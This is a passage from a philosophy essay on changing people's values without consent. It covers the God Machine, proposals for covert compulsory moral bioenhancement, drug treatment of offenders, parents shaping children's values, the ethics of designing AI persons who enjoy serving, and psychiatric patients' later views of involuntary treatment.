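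For a total utilitarian, the gain in total welfare is enough to justify the pill. Any other defender must explain why she should bear a burden for other people's sake. He could say that she was about to harm them, that she owes them help and isn't doing her share, or that she is liable to the change, meaning that because of something she has done, it wouldn't wrong her. None of these claims seems true of a keen gardener, but they may be true of some people. Much of the debate on moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other direct means to make people behave better, is about who those people are.

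### The God Machine

In *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagine an extreme case, a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to do something like murder, torture or rape, and makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. People remain free to commit lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and cheating on their taxes.

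Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. Being murdered is much worse for the victim than being unable to murder is for the would-be murderer. They add that nobody's right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities. It follows that the machine may stop murders but should leave petty thieves alone.

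In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) objects that people need the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that virtue requires choice, and that doing good is a choice only for someone who could have done otherwise: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." If the machine makes murder impossible, no one deserves credit anymore for refraining from it.

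Persson and Savulescu reply with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a man thinks about killing his brother and decides against it because it would be wrong. The machine would have stopped him if he had decided to do it, but it didn't have to. He decided for the same reasons he would have had without the machine, so he seems to deserve the same credit. Similarly, someone who stays in a room because he likes the company stays freely, even if the door is locked and he never tries it.

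This is a good reply for people who would have behaved well anyway. The man whom the machine stops from killing his brother deserves no credit, but his brother survives. Harris also objects that people could no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that nobody's moral education justifies the torture of a child, and that people could still learn from smaller mistakes.

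*Better living through chemistry* raises an objection that Frankfurt's example doesn't answer. It draws on Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree when somebody else has power over them, even if that person never uses it, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master. On this view, the machine would make people unfree even though it would be idle most of the time. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. But they would put some acts, such as killing innocent people, permanently on the list, and the machine would alter any member who was about to vote to remove those acts.

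The God Machine hardly changes anyone's values, though. The man who wanted to kill his brother may hate him just as much tomorrow. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who loses only the freedom to act on his immoral motives may still have them. Thomas Douglas's definition of moral enhancement requires better motives, so by that definition such a person hasn't been morally enhanced. We could therefore accept the machine and still object to a pill that made the man love his brother.

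Harris's objection is weaker against a pill that increases sympathy, because someone who feels more sympathy can still do wrong. Persson and Savulescu say that women in general are more sympathetic than men, and Harris agrees with them that women are no less free.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that techniques aimed at people's attitudes, such as a pill that changes motives, bypass their reasoning and make them passive recipients, even if they consent. Persson and Savulescu reply that sympathy is always a response to something, such as another person's pain. On their view, a good drug would make people better able to respond to reasons for sympathy, rather than making them sympathetic at random. But that describes how someone might reason after taking the drug. A person who was secretly given it in his tea still had no chance to reason about whether to become more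 sympathetic.

### Compulsory enhancement, in secret

The God Machine acts only on people about to do something terrible, but in 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued for changing everybody. They summarized their main premises in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011): people can now wipe out life on Earth, it is easier to harm than to benefit, and traditional moral education probably won't be enough to keep us safe. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use that power, and they are the least likely to volunteer for treatment. A safe and effective treatment would therefore have to be compulsory.

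Harris disputes the premise that harming people is easier than saving them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in 2007, most of them within minutes, and that hardly anyone can save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that a passenger probably saved all 290 people on a plane over Detroit in 2009 by jumping on a man who was trying to blow it up. But the passenger could save them only because somebody was about to kill them, so the example does little to reassure us about weapons that one person could use in secret.

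According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu's later work has moved away from universal compulsion. Parker Crutchfield went further in the other direction. Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Moral enhancement is necessary to prevent "ultimate harm", which means the end of humanity or a condition so bad that life isn't worth living.
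2. The enhancement is safe and effective.
3. If it is compulsory, it is a public health measure, and we should judge it by the values of public health.
4. A secret programme does better by those values overall than an open one.

He concludes that if enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He imagines doctors giving it to children along with their vaccinations, without telling the parents, or officials adding it to the water supply.

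The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Crutchfield says that people would refuse an open programme, which would leave everyone in more danger, and that the state would have to fine, isolate or imprison those who refused. Rich people could pay the fines more easily, so an open programme would also be less equal. People can't avoid a programme they don't know about, or suffer from knowing about it. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme is more transparent and may be better for trust and solidarity, but he thinks these matter less than utility, liberty, equality and fairness.

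Crutchfield even thinks secrecy is better for autonomy, which requires people to embrace their values as their own. Someone who knows that the government made him kind will find it hard to regard his kindness as his own. If he doesn't know, he has no reason to disown it. But this argument has the same fault as justifying a change by the approval it produces. It implies that the better a manipulator hides what he is doing, the more autonomous his victims are.

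Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, gives the fullest reply. He grants that an open programme would miss more people, but asks how much this would raise the risk. In the summer of 2021, about 3 per cent of people in the UK had refused a Covid vaccine. Disguising it as a flu vaccine might have reached them, but he doesn't think that would have justified the deception. He also points out that people who don't know about a restriction on their liberty are just as restricted. And only an open programme lets people dissent. Dissenters may face serious consequences, but they can decide for themselves whether dissent is worth it.

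Crutchfield could answer that vaccination is a poor comparison. A vaccine can do a great deal of good if 97 per cent of people take it, but if one person can destroy the world, the 3 per cent who refuse enhancement are still a danger. This reply also counts against his own programme. If the drug failed in only one person in a thousand, about 8 million people in a population of 8 billion would remain unenhanced. Either a few unenhanced people are an acceptable risk, in which case the state could tolerate some open refusals, or they aren't, and enhancing people secretly may not prevent the catastrophe either.

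Others reject the third premise. Alexander Zambrano denied that compulsory enhancement would meet the conditions for restricting liberty on public health grounds, and Crutchfield defended his argument in *It’s better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* (2025) uses the example of putting a drug like oxytocin in the water to reduce hostility between social groups. This would use medicine to produce a public good, but the paper says we have compelling reasons not to count it as a genuine public health activity. Austin-Eames thinks the classification matters less than it seems, since we would have to consider utility, liberty and trust whatever we called the programme.

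Crutchfield's 2019 conclusion is conditional, and he admits that anyone who is sure the state may not secretly change its citizens' values can conclude instead that it may not make enhancement compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), however, he argues outright that everyone should receive the enhancement without knowing it.

### Criminals

Unlike convicted criminals, most of the people in Crutchfield's programme have done nothing to deserve it. The best-known fictional case of forced moral improvement is Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), in which Alex, a young criminal, beats, rapes and finally kills. In prison, doctors inject him with a drug that makes him sick and force him to watch violent films. Afterwards the thought of violence makes him ill, so he can't hit anyone, even to defend himself. He also can't bear the music he loves, because the doctors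 played it with the films.

Alex behaves better, but he doesn't care about his victims any more than before. The treatment is closer to the God Machine than to the forced pill, except that it also disables him in ways that protect nobody. Much of the story's horror comes from these side effects, so the story isn't a good guide to what we should think of a treatment that worked properly.

In less dramatic, real cases, some courts and parole boards require sex offenders to have injections that lower their testosterone, or require addicts to take a substitute for their drug. Both critics and defenders have usually assumed that such treatment is permissible only with the offender's valid consent. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) challenges that assumption by comparing an injection with prison.

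Douglas imagines "minimal incarceration", a humane prison that severely restricts people's movement and company but is no more dangerous than life outside. It would be very wrong to put an innocent person there. Most people think the state may put some criminals there without their consent, so committing a crime must weaken a person's rights to free movement and association. Douglas asks why committing a crime shouldn't also weaken the right to bodily integrity enough to permit an injection. If preventing crime can justify years of confinement, it is hard to see why it could never justify a drug.

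One answer is that rights over our bodies are harder to lose than rights to move freely. Douglas tests this with two women who each carry a deadly virus. The only way to stop Jill from infecting others is to quarantine her for three months, and the only way to stop Jane is to inject her with a drug that won't cure her. Both refuse. Douglas doesn't think it's clear that more lives must be at risk to justify injecting Jane than to justify quarantining Jill.

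In Elizabeth Shaw's example, Joe sometimes loses consciousness while driving, and the authorities could either ban him from driving or forcibly inject him with a drug that keeps him awake. The ban seems better, even though he lives in a remote cottage and needs the car to see his friends. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, agrees, but says this is because a driving ban is much milder than prison and may not violate Joe's rights at all. That seems right, since the injection would look much less bad if the alternative were to lock Joe in his cottage for years.

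However, Barn (2016) notes in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* that the comparison with prison depends on two claims: that imprisonment without consent is justifiable, and that imposing it is not meaningfully different from imposing medical treatment. The comparison therefore gives someone who thinks prisons are indefensible no reason to accept the injections.

The second claim is more doubtful when the drug changes the offender's mind. A prisoner can spend his sentence thinking that the law is unjust, or that he was right to hit the man, and nobody can stop him. He can also come to regret what he did, and he will have reached that conclusion himself. If a drug changes what he cares about, it also changes how he judges his crime, his sentence and the people who gave him the drug. Douglas's article doesn't answer this objection, because it is about bodily integrity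 rather than mental integrity.

He could extend the argument by saying that prison also changes people's minds, often for the worse, and that a crime might weaken the right to mental integrity just as it weakens the right to free movement. But we don't normally think that criminals lose all their rights to the same degree. A thief can lose his liberty for a year and keep his right to decide whether to have children, or his right to believe in God. The state needs to show that the criminal has lost enough of his right to mental integrity to permit the particular change it wants to make. Lowering a rapist's sex drive for the length of his sentence is quite different from making him love different friends, politics and religion.

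How long the change lasts also matters. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* describes an argument that offenders may be liable to punishment but not to a loss of functioning that outlasts their sentences. This argument would rule out what the doctors did to Alex but not a lasting improvement, and it implies that the state may even owe offenders help to recover from prison. But a crime that deserves two years in prison can't easily justify a permanent change of values, even for the better, because the change would last long after the sentence ended.

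### Consent in exchange for release

In practice, offenders can often avoid the treatment by staying in prison. Critics say this makes their consent worthless. Douglas quotes Kari Vanderzyl, who calls the choice between castration and a long sentence "inherently coercive", and William Green, who argues that a man facing such a loss of liberty can't choose freely.

But terrible alternatives don't always invalidate consent. A man with cancer may agree to chemotherapy only because he will die without it, and his doctor can still rely on his agreement. A prisoner who accepts a curfew in exchange for early release has presumably consented to the curfew. If Green were right that the threat of prison makes free choice impossible, the prisoner's consent would seem to be invalid.

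A more important question is whether the state is entitled to keep him in prison if he refuses. Suppose a fair sentence for his crime is six years, and the parole board offers to release him after two if he takes a drug. He has an option he wasn't owed, and if he turns it down, he is no worse off than he should be. Now suppose a fair sentence is two years, and the judge gives him six so that he will agree to the drug. The choice looks the same to him, but the judge is threatening him with four years he doesn't deserve, so his agreement is no better than that of a man who hands his wallet to a robber.

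The English mathematician Alan Turing faced a choice of this kind in 1952, when a court convicted him of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with a man. He accepted a year of hormone treatment to stay out of prison. He had done nothing wrong, so the state should not have threatened him with prison, and his agreement to the treatment doesn't excuse the state.

Consent also has to be informed. Alex is two years into a fourteen-year sentence, and he agrees to his treatment because it will get him out of prison within weeks. But nobody explains what the treatment involves, and he thinks the injections are vitamins. His consent would therefore be invalid even if he had been free to refuse.

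If Douglas is right, some injections may not require valid consent. Offering the choice can still be better than imposing either option. Douglas notes, when discussing quarantine, that requiring someone to accept either confinement or treatment leaves them more autonomy than choosing for them. The same is true of a prisoner who is liable to at least one of the two. But a choice between two things the state may not do to him would hardly respect his autonomy.

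### A murderer, a miser and an unpopular neighbour

We can see how much depends on who the person is by using the figures from version three in every case. Somebody changes a person's values without consent, which lowers that person's welfare by 40 units and raises other people's by 90. A total utilitarian has the same reason to make the change whoever the person is.

If a man is about to murder his brother and nothing else will stop him in time, most people think we may shoot him. It would be strange if we were allowed to kill him but not to give him a pill that made him stop wanting to kill, since he would presumably rather lose one desire than his life. But this justifies only what is needed to save the brother. If the police can arrest the man instead, they should. If a pill that calms him for an hour would be enough, we may not use one that also makes him give up his religion.

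It also matters that he really is about to do it. Suppose a test picks out a hundred violent-looking men, ten of whom would go on to kill. If we change them all, we prevent ten murders and replace the values of ninety men who would never have killed anyone. The God Machine avoids this problem because Persson and Savulescu stipulate that it reads minds perfectly. Anyone running a real programme would have to justify it to the ninety, who aren't liable to anything. The best justification would be that they are like Jill, who has done nothing wrong but has to stay in quarantine. That argument works only if the danger is very great. Unlike the ninety, Jill also goes home after three months with her values intact.

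Suppose an ordinary woman gives little to charity and could be made more generous. She isn't about to attack anyone, but she may still owe something to people in need. If a hospital needs 1,000 hours of help a month and the town has a hundred adults who could each give ten, she isn't doing her share if she gives none. But a pill that makes her give forty hours while her neighbours give nothing would be unfair to her. Giving everyone the pill would be fairer, as Crutchfield says of his programme, but it still seems the wrong way to collect what they owe. The town could instead tax them and hire nurses. She would lose some money but keep her values, and she could still oppose the tax.

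Persson and Savulescu might say that many people already believe they should do more for the poor but aren't moved enough to do it. For them, greater sympathy would serve a value they already have. That is a good reason to offer them the pill, and some may well take it. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul discuss people who make a similar choice when they pick careers to do the most good, though the work may change what they care about in ways they can't foresee. But people's failure to live up to their own ideals doesn't give anyone else the right to enforce those ideals with drugs.

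The right not to change that Silver defends would protect the ordinary woman even if society gained from changing her. But he thinks criminals may forfeit this right, and so may a bully, because the way a bully lives violates other people's rights. Silver allows that comfortable people may already have forfeited it too if, as some philosophers argue, they are complicit in harms to the global poor. The ordinary woman would then be more like the bully. Even so, we would usually want the bully to stop bullying before we considered changing his character, and comfortable people could stop contributing to the harm and pay compensation.

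Finally, take a man who harms nobody but whose neighbours can't stand him because they despise his religion. If a pill converted him to theirs, ninety neighbours would each gain one unit of welfare. But he isn't threatening them, he has done nothing to make himself liable, and he doesn't owe them his conversion as his share of anything. With nine hundred neighbours, the gain would be ten times as large, but none of them would have any more right to it.

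His neighbors may sincerely suffer from his presence. But a pill that made them stop minding him would relieve that suffering just as well, and he could keep his religion. If they refuse to take it because their dislike of him is part of who they are, he can object to a pill that changes his religion for the same reason.

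## Shaping values before consent is possible

Anyone who thinks it wrong to give people new values without their consent has to explain why parents may do it. Parents teach a girl to share, raise her with or without a religion, and choose a school that teaches her what to admire. A small child can't consent to any of this, because she is neither competent nor informed. If shaping values always required consent, nearly every parent would have wronged their children. Hardly anyone believes that, so requiring consent in every case seems too strict.

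The woman's capacity for devotion to a husband and friends grew out of an upbringing she didn't consent to. The man with the pill might therefore say that when she refuses it, she is only defending one set of imposed values against another.

One reply is that a young child has no settled values to override and has made no decision like the one the man overruled. Somebody also has to shape a child's values, since even parents who never mention religion affect what their son will think of it, whereas the man could have left the woman alone. The woman also has a claim to her values however she first acquired them. She has lived by them for years, dropping some and keeping others, and on Silver's account the right not to change protects that history of choices.

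But this reply would excuse some terrible parents. If a couple start early enough, they can raise their daughter to want nothing except to obey her future husband without overriding any settled values. The reply also gets weaker as children grow. A nine-year-old who refuses to eat animals has a moral commitment, and parents who mock her out of it are overriding that commitment. Defenders of consent therefore need a separate principle about how adults may shape people who can't yet consent.

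They could say that parents may instil values as long as they also build the child's capacity to revise them. Suppose two families teach their daughters the same religion. One family answers their daughter's doubts and lets her meet people who believe other things. The other tells their daughter that doubters go to hell and keeps her away from them. Both daughters may be devout at thirty, but only the first could easily have come to believe something else.

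Parents who do this are still imposing a value, since they have decided that their daughter should question things, and she might have been happier if she didn't. But she can use that value to reject the rest of what they taught her. The principle doesn't rule out every pill, though. If the forced pill leaves the woman's reasoning intact, she could perhaps use it to reject her new love of science. The important difference is that the woman, unlike the daughter, had already decided for herself what to care about, and the man ignored her decision.

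The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed another limit, a child's right to an open future. Adults have a right to choose their careers and religions and to decide whether to have children. A baby can't exercise these rights, but Feinberg thought adults must save them for her, and that someone could violate them before she is old enough to use them. A surgeon who needlessly sterilises a baby girl takes away a choice she would have had as an adult, even though she has no desire for children yet.

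Parents can't keep every option open. A girl with ten free hours a week can't train seriously as both a gymnast and a violinist. So a child's right to an open future has to protect a reasonable range of lives, rather than the largest possible number. It also has to protect the child's ability to want those lives. If a boy can legally leave his parents' sect at eighteen, but they have taught him to feel sick at the thought, his future isn't very open.

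### Two lives the child would be glad of

Even parents who accept all these limits may have to choose between two good lives for their child. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses a hearing mother whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. She has to decide whether he should have cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve so that profoundly deaf people can perceive sound, particularly speech. Implants generally work best if a child gets them before the age of three, so she can't wait and ask him.

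Stevie, who is deaf, will probably grow up to be glad of his mother's choice about cochlear implants, whichever she makes. If she decides against them, he will probably come to value his place among deaf people. The example comes from Elizabeth Harman, who used it to criticise reasoning from the mother's own future gladness. Howard asks instead whether Stevie's gladness could show that the choice was a permissible way to treat him.

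John Rawls rejected a similar argument about a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon a philosophical belief and later approve of the treatment. Howard agrees that the patient's approval can't justify the treatment if the treatment simply implanted it, but thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and a person can develop values over time that she is able to defend, even if they began with someone else's decision, such as those parents constantly make for their children.

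Later approval alone still isn't enough to justify shaping someone who can't yet consent. An old clown from the Fratellini family once explained on French television why good young clowns had become scarce. His father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and people now disapproved of doing this.

Howard's remedy is to ask what the child would think of each option, including the one the parent is inclined to reject. If a girl would be glad to have had piano lessons and would regret not having had them, her parents may make her take them. The table compares this example with Howard's cases, including one about Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*.

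| Decision | If the parents go ahead | If they don't | What the child's attitudes support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piano lessons | Glad | Regrets it | The lessons |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only making the best of it | Glad, with good reason | Leaving his legs alone |
| Implants for Stevie | Glad, with good reason | Glad, with good reason | Neither option |
| Sending Milo to school | Wishes he were at home | Wishes he were at school | Neither option |

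The clown's father has to admit that his son's gladness may be an adaptive preference, because he breaks the boy's legs to narrow his options to clowning. Howard thinks Stevie's mother needn't admit anything similar, because she can reasonably hold that a deaf man can pursue the same variety of worthwhile lives as a man with implants, and that many of his obstacles come from how other people treat deafness.

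We can't use Howard's method to decide about the implants until we have decided whether deafness seriously narrows a boy's options, and that is much of what people disagree about. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear. If someone also thinks that deafness seriously narrows the boy's options, then by Howard's method the boy's gladness at being deaf is as suspect as the clown's, and his attitudes favour the implants.

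The mother also can't decide by asking which choice would make Stevie gladder. Howard rules this out because her choice will shape the values Stevie uses to judge it.

A parent can still choose wrongly when approval is inconclusive. Howard says that parents must then deliberate on other grounds. Cochlear implant surgery is invasive, which counts against doing it unnecessarily. If implants at a young age limit a child's access to sign language, his overall language may suffer even though his speech improves. The family's circumstances matter too. A deaf single mother who signs at home might reasonably decide against implants even if she thinks her son would benefit most from having them. Some advocates for deaf infants also say that giving implants by default is disrespectful to deaf people in general.

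The idea of an open future suggests that a parent should prefer the choice that leaves the child more of the other life. A boy with implants who also learns to sign would have much of both, though Howard reports that medical experts recommend using spoken language with such children at home and at school.

Approval doesn't settle which of the woman's two lives to choose either. But nobody had to choose for her, because she can decide for herself, whereas somebody has to choose for a baby like Stevie.

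### Minds made to enjoy serving

If consent protects only those who already have values, a designer can avoid the problem by choosing a being's values before it exists. Philosophers discuss this using cases of artificial minds, and assume for the sake of argument that these minds have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. The argument doesn't depend on whether any existing AI system has moral status.

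In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines AI servants about as intelligent as humans. They want only to serve, and they enjoy it. They never have to do anything immoral, and they could leave at any time but never want to. They have had these desires for as long as they have existed.

Most of the objections to the forced pill don't apply here. The designers didn't override a refusal or replace anybody. The servants have no earlier attachments to lose, so there is no loss like the 30 units subtracted in the woman's case. If each servant gets 320 units of welfare and people benefit from its work, a total utilitarian has good reason to make more of them. A servant can hardly complain that it would have been better off with other desires, because a mind with such different desires would presumably have been a different mind. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends creating such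 servants, compares them to employees. If a man can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, perhaps we may design a mind that would make the same choice after reflection.

Bales objects that the designers would impair the servants' autonomy. A servant vacuums because somebody wants a clean room and cooks because somebody wants dinner, so all of its aims depend on what other people want. Bales compares the servant to a wife in one of Thomas Hill's examples, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and seems to lack self-respect. Unlike the servant, even she has some independent desires.

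Bales also has to explain why ordinary parents don't impair their children's autonomy, since they too influence a mind from outside. One explanation, which he takes from Alfred Mele, is that such influence is illegitimate when it compels someone to have a desire she can't shed. Humans may be born with a few such desires, for food and warmth, but we have many others that we can lose. Nothing in the servant could lead it to give up serving. Bales prefers to say that the influence is illegitimate when it disrespects someone's agency, as when designers make a mind to be their tool. He suspects that designers could choose a mind's goals without impairing its autonomy if they aimed at its flourishing and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

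On his account, the parents who raise their daughter only to obey also act wrongly. They treat her as a tool for somebody else's purposes, even though they don't override her values.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) bases his objection on self-respect. His main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is happy to sacrifice herself for a girl called Josie and can't value herself as Josie's equal. A more extreme example is the animal in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that cheerfully offers diners parts of its body.

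Schwitzgebel replies to Petersen that a human dishwasher had, or should have had, a long childhood in which to explore his values and perhaps reject those of his parents. He thinks AI persons should have something similar. He also thinks self-respect matters apart from that history. His example is a man who has cleaned up in a university cafeteria since the 1980s, reads in the evenings, and rides his motorcycle at weekends. The job suits the man's interests, so he can serve other people without putting himself beneath them.

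If a robot had enough self-respect to quit when conditions became bad enough, its makers couldn't rely on it always to put human interests first. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, discusses Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) in connection with this tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Schwitzgebel would make an exception for creating one safe and obedient AI person if that were the only way to save humanity.

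It is harder to show that the designers wrong a happy servant that would otherwise not exist. Bales points out that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. But the husband overrode a choice his wife had made, so Gregory Kavka's example is closer to the servant's case. A couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery, and the child is better off as a slave than if it had never existed. Bales agrees with Kavka that this is wrong.

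Still, Bales's servant has none of the desires that slavery presumably frustrates in a human. If we imagine a slave's life without frustration, fear or force, the remaining objection is to servility itself. I think many people would still object, but Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants.

The philosopher Pruss (2026) would rule out even a design that served only the mind's own flourishing. He argues that we make artifacts to serve our purposes, and that we have no right to impose any purpose on a person's life, including the purpose of living freely. His argument would be too strong if it also condemned a couple who had a baby because they wanted it to live a free life, but he adds that designers have much more control over a digital person's basic purposes than parents have over a child's.

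Designing a mind differs from altering one that already has values, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Bales notes that if training changes an AI's desires, the AI might undergo something like brainwashing. Suppose a half-trained mind already loves chess, and its makers train it to love ironing instead. They would be removing an existing attachment, perhaps against the mind's refusal, so the objections to the forced pill apply again.

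The difference also matters once a servant exists. Suppose somebody who pities Klara wants to rewrite her desires so that she cares more about her own life. She would presumably refuse, because she wants above all to look after Josie. People who oppose the forced pill may have to say that it was wrong to give Klara her values and that it would also be wrong to replace them now without her consent. Silver's account might permit the change early on, just as it might permit reversing the forced pill the morning after. By the end of the novel Klara has served for years, but it is doubtful that those years made her values her own if she could never have wanted anything else.

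## What people say after treatment they refused

Doctors sometimes treat psychiatric patients against their will, and researchers have later asked those patients what they think of the treatment. Their answers are the closest real evidence on whether people would approve afterwards of having their values changed without consent, though no real drug replaces one set of values with another as neatly as the forced pill does.

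In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed the "thank you" theory of involuntary treatment. It holds that doctors may override a refusal if the patient isn't competent to make it and the treatment is likely to help, because the patient will be grateful after recovering. Researchers can at least check whether patients later express gratitude.

### How many patients come to approve

Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of arriving at two American psychiatric hospitals. About a third of them were there involuntarily. The researchers asked the patients whether they needed to be in hospital, and interviewed 270 of them again a few weeks after they had gone home. Of the 64 patients who had first said no, 33 (52 per cent) now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who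 had first said yes now said that they had not.

The 52 per cent figure overstates the support for Stone's theory. Some of the 64 had entered hospital voluntarily, although they didn't think they needed to, and these patients were more likely to change their minds. Among the involuntary patients who had said they didn't need hospital, 61 per cent still said so afterwards.

Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed eighteen studies and found that between 33 and 81 per cent of involuntary patients later regarded the admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial. The range is hard to interpret because these are different judgements. A patient can believe that the drugs cured him and still think it was wrong to lock him up to give them to him.

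A later English study, which *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* summarises, followed patients for much longer. Researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients from 22 hospitals in their first week. A year later they asked the patients they could still reach to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and only 40 per cent gave a rating above 5. Patients who were unhappy with their treatment in the first week were less likely to approve a year later.

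*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (2016) reports that 847 of 1,353 patients (62.6 per cent) in ten European countries approved of their admission three months later. Approval was lower among those whom staff had medicated by force (57.7 per cent) than among the rest (64.6 per cent).

The more recent evidence is also mixed. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), two thirds of the patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there. For *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment* (2025), Linstow and Urfer-Parnas interviewed nine patients with schizophrenia at discharge in Denmark, and none of them thought the admission had been wholly necessary. Nine people are too few to show how common that opinion is, but their answers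 do show that patients can still hold it after treatment.

### Who answers, and when

Many patients never answer the second set of questions. The English hospitals had 1,570 eligible patients, and the researchers reached 396 of them, about a quarter, after a year. If 40 per cent of those 396 approved, that is about 158 people. The approval rate among all eligible patients would then be 10 per cent if the other 1,174 all disapproved, or 85 per cent if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers thought a complete follow-up might have lowered the 40 per cent figure.

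Gardner and colleagues lost fewer people to follow-up, and those they lost had been as likely as the rest to say at first that they needed to be in hospital. An earlier team, led by Kane, chose 35 patients for a second interview because they had strongly objected to being committed. Extreme opinions tend to soften with time, so some of these patients would probably have become less hostile even if the treatment had done nothing for them.

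Patients who want to go home, or who may need the same doctors again, also have a reason to sound grateful. Of the 1,353 patients in the ten-country study, 152 were still in hospital when interviewed, and the South African and Danish patients answered at discharge. Gardner and colleagues reduced the pressure to sound grateful by interviewing people who were back in the community and telling them that the interviewers weren't clinical staff and would keep their answers confidential.

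None of these researchers sought the later views of patients whose doctors had respected their refusals. If 60 per cent of patients treated against their will came to approve of the treatment, and 60 per cent of similar patients left untreated came to approve of being left alone, later approval would favour neither policy. Howard's method for parents requires this comparison, because parents must consider what the child would think of each option.

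### Approving of the result but not the coercion

Most of the patients who changed their minds still didn't express gratitude. At both interviews, Gardner and colleagues asked patients how much choice and control they had had, whether anyone had threatened them, how fairly people had treated them and how they felt about it, and the answers hardly changed. A better mood alone therefore probably doesn't explain why patients came to agree they had needed hospital, since it should have improved these other answers too.

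Patients who felt coerced at the start were also less likely to change their minds about needing hospital. Of the 45 who felt coerced, 20 changed their minds (44 per cent), compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't feel coerced (72 per cent). Perhaps people find it harder to admit they needed something after somebody has forced it on them. Doctors may also have used more force on the patients who disagreed with them most.

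There was a similar gap in South Africa, where only a little over a third of the patients were pleased to have been in hospital. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that many patients later accepted that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to get them to eat, but still had a low opinion of the experience. Some of the patients Katsakou later interviewed thought they had needed urgent treatment, but that a shorter voluntary stay or care in the community might have been enough.

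Some patients are grateful, while others feel violated. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, quotes one patient who described the hospital as "my first encounter with care". *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young people with anorexia are later thankful for compulsory treatment, particularly if they have good relationships with their carers and the staff. But *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients said their treatment had violated them as a person.

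These findings matter for the forced pill because someone can be glad of the result and still object to the act, as with Chwang's prankster. Many patients seem to be better off but still object to having been treated against their will.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, claimed less for later approval. He thought that if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, this may show that doctors were right not to place "excessive value on the earlier refusal". Later approval is evidence about what kind of refusal it was, but it doesn't cancel the refusal. Whether such evidence exists for the woman depends on what the treatment does to people's values.

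### Restored or replaced

Suppose a man becomes manic, tries to give away his savings, and fights the nurses who want to treat him. A month later he is well and relieved that they stopped him. He cared about his children's future before he fell ill and cares about it again, so like the man at Mill's bridge, he approves of the intervention because of values he had all along.

The pill causes the woman's approval, so even if every recovered patient were grateful, we couldn't infer that her gratitude would justify anything. She was also competent when she refused, whereas the manic man's illness prevented him from weighing the matter properly.

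A study at a London psychiatric hospital in 2006 and 2007 gives this contrast some support. Researchers found 115 newly admitted patients who lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment, and saw 94 of them again about a month later or at discharge. Thirty-five had regained the capacity, and 29 of those (83 per cent) said that others had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 who hadn't regained it and could answer the question, 20 (41 per cent) said the same.

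The group of 35 is small, and selection could also explain the difference, since the patients who regained capacity were presumably the ones treatment had helped most. People tend to approve of treatments that work, and the woman would also say that the pill worked.

The psychiatric evidence supports a forced antidote better than it supports the forced pill. Suppose an infection, rather than a man with a pill, had made the woman stop loving her husband and want only to read science. If doctors cured the infection against her will, she would love her husband again and would probably be glad. That is much closer to a manic man's recovery than the forced pill is. But the infection leaves her able to understand and weigh her options, and on Stone's theory doctors may override only a refusal that isn't competent.

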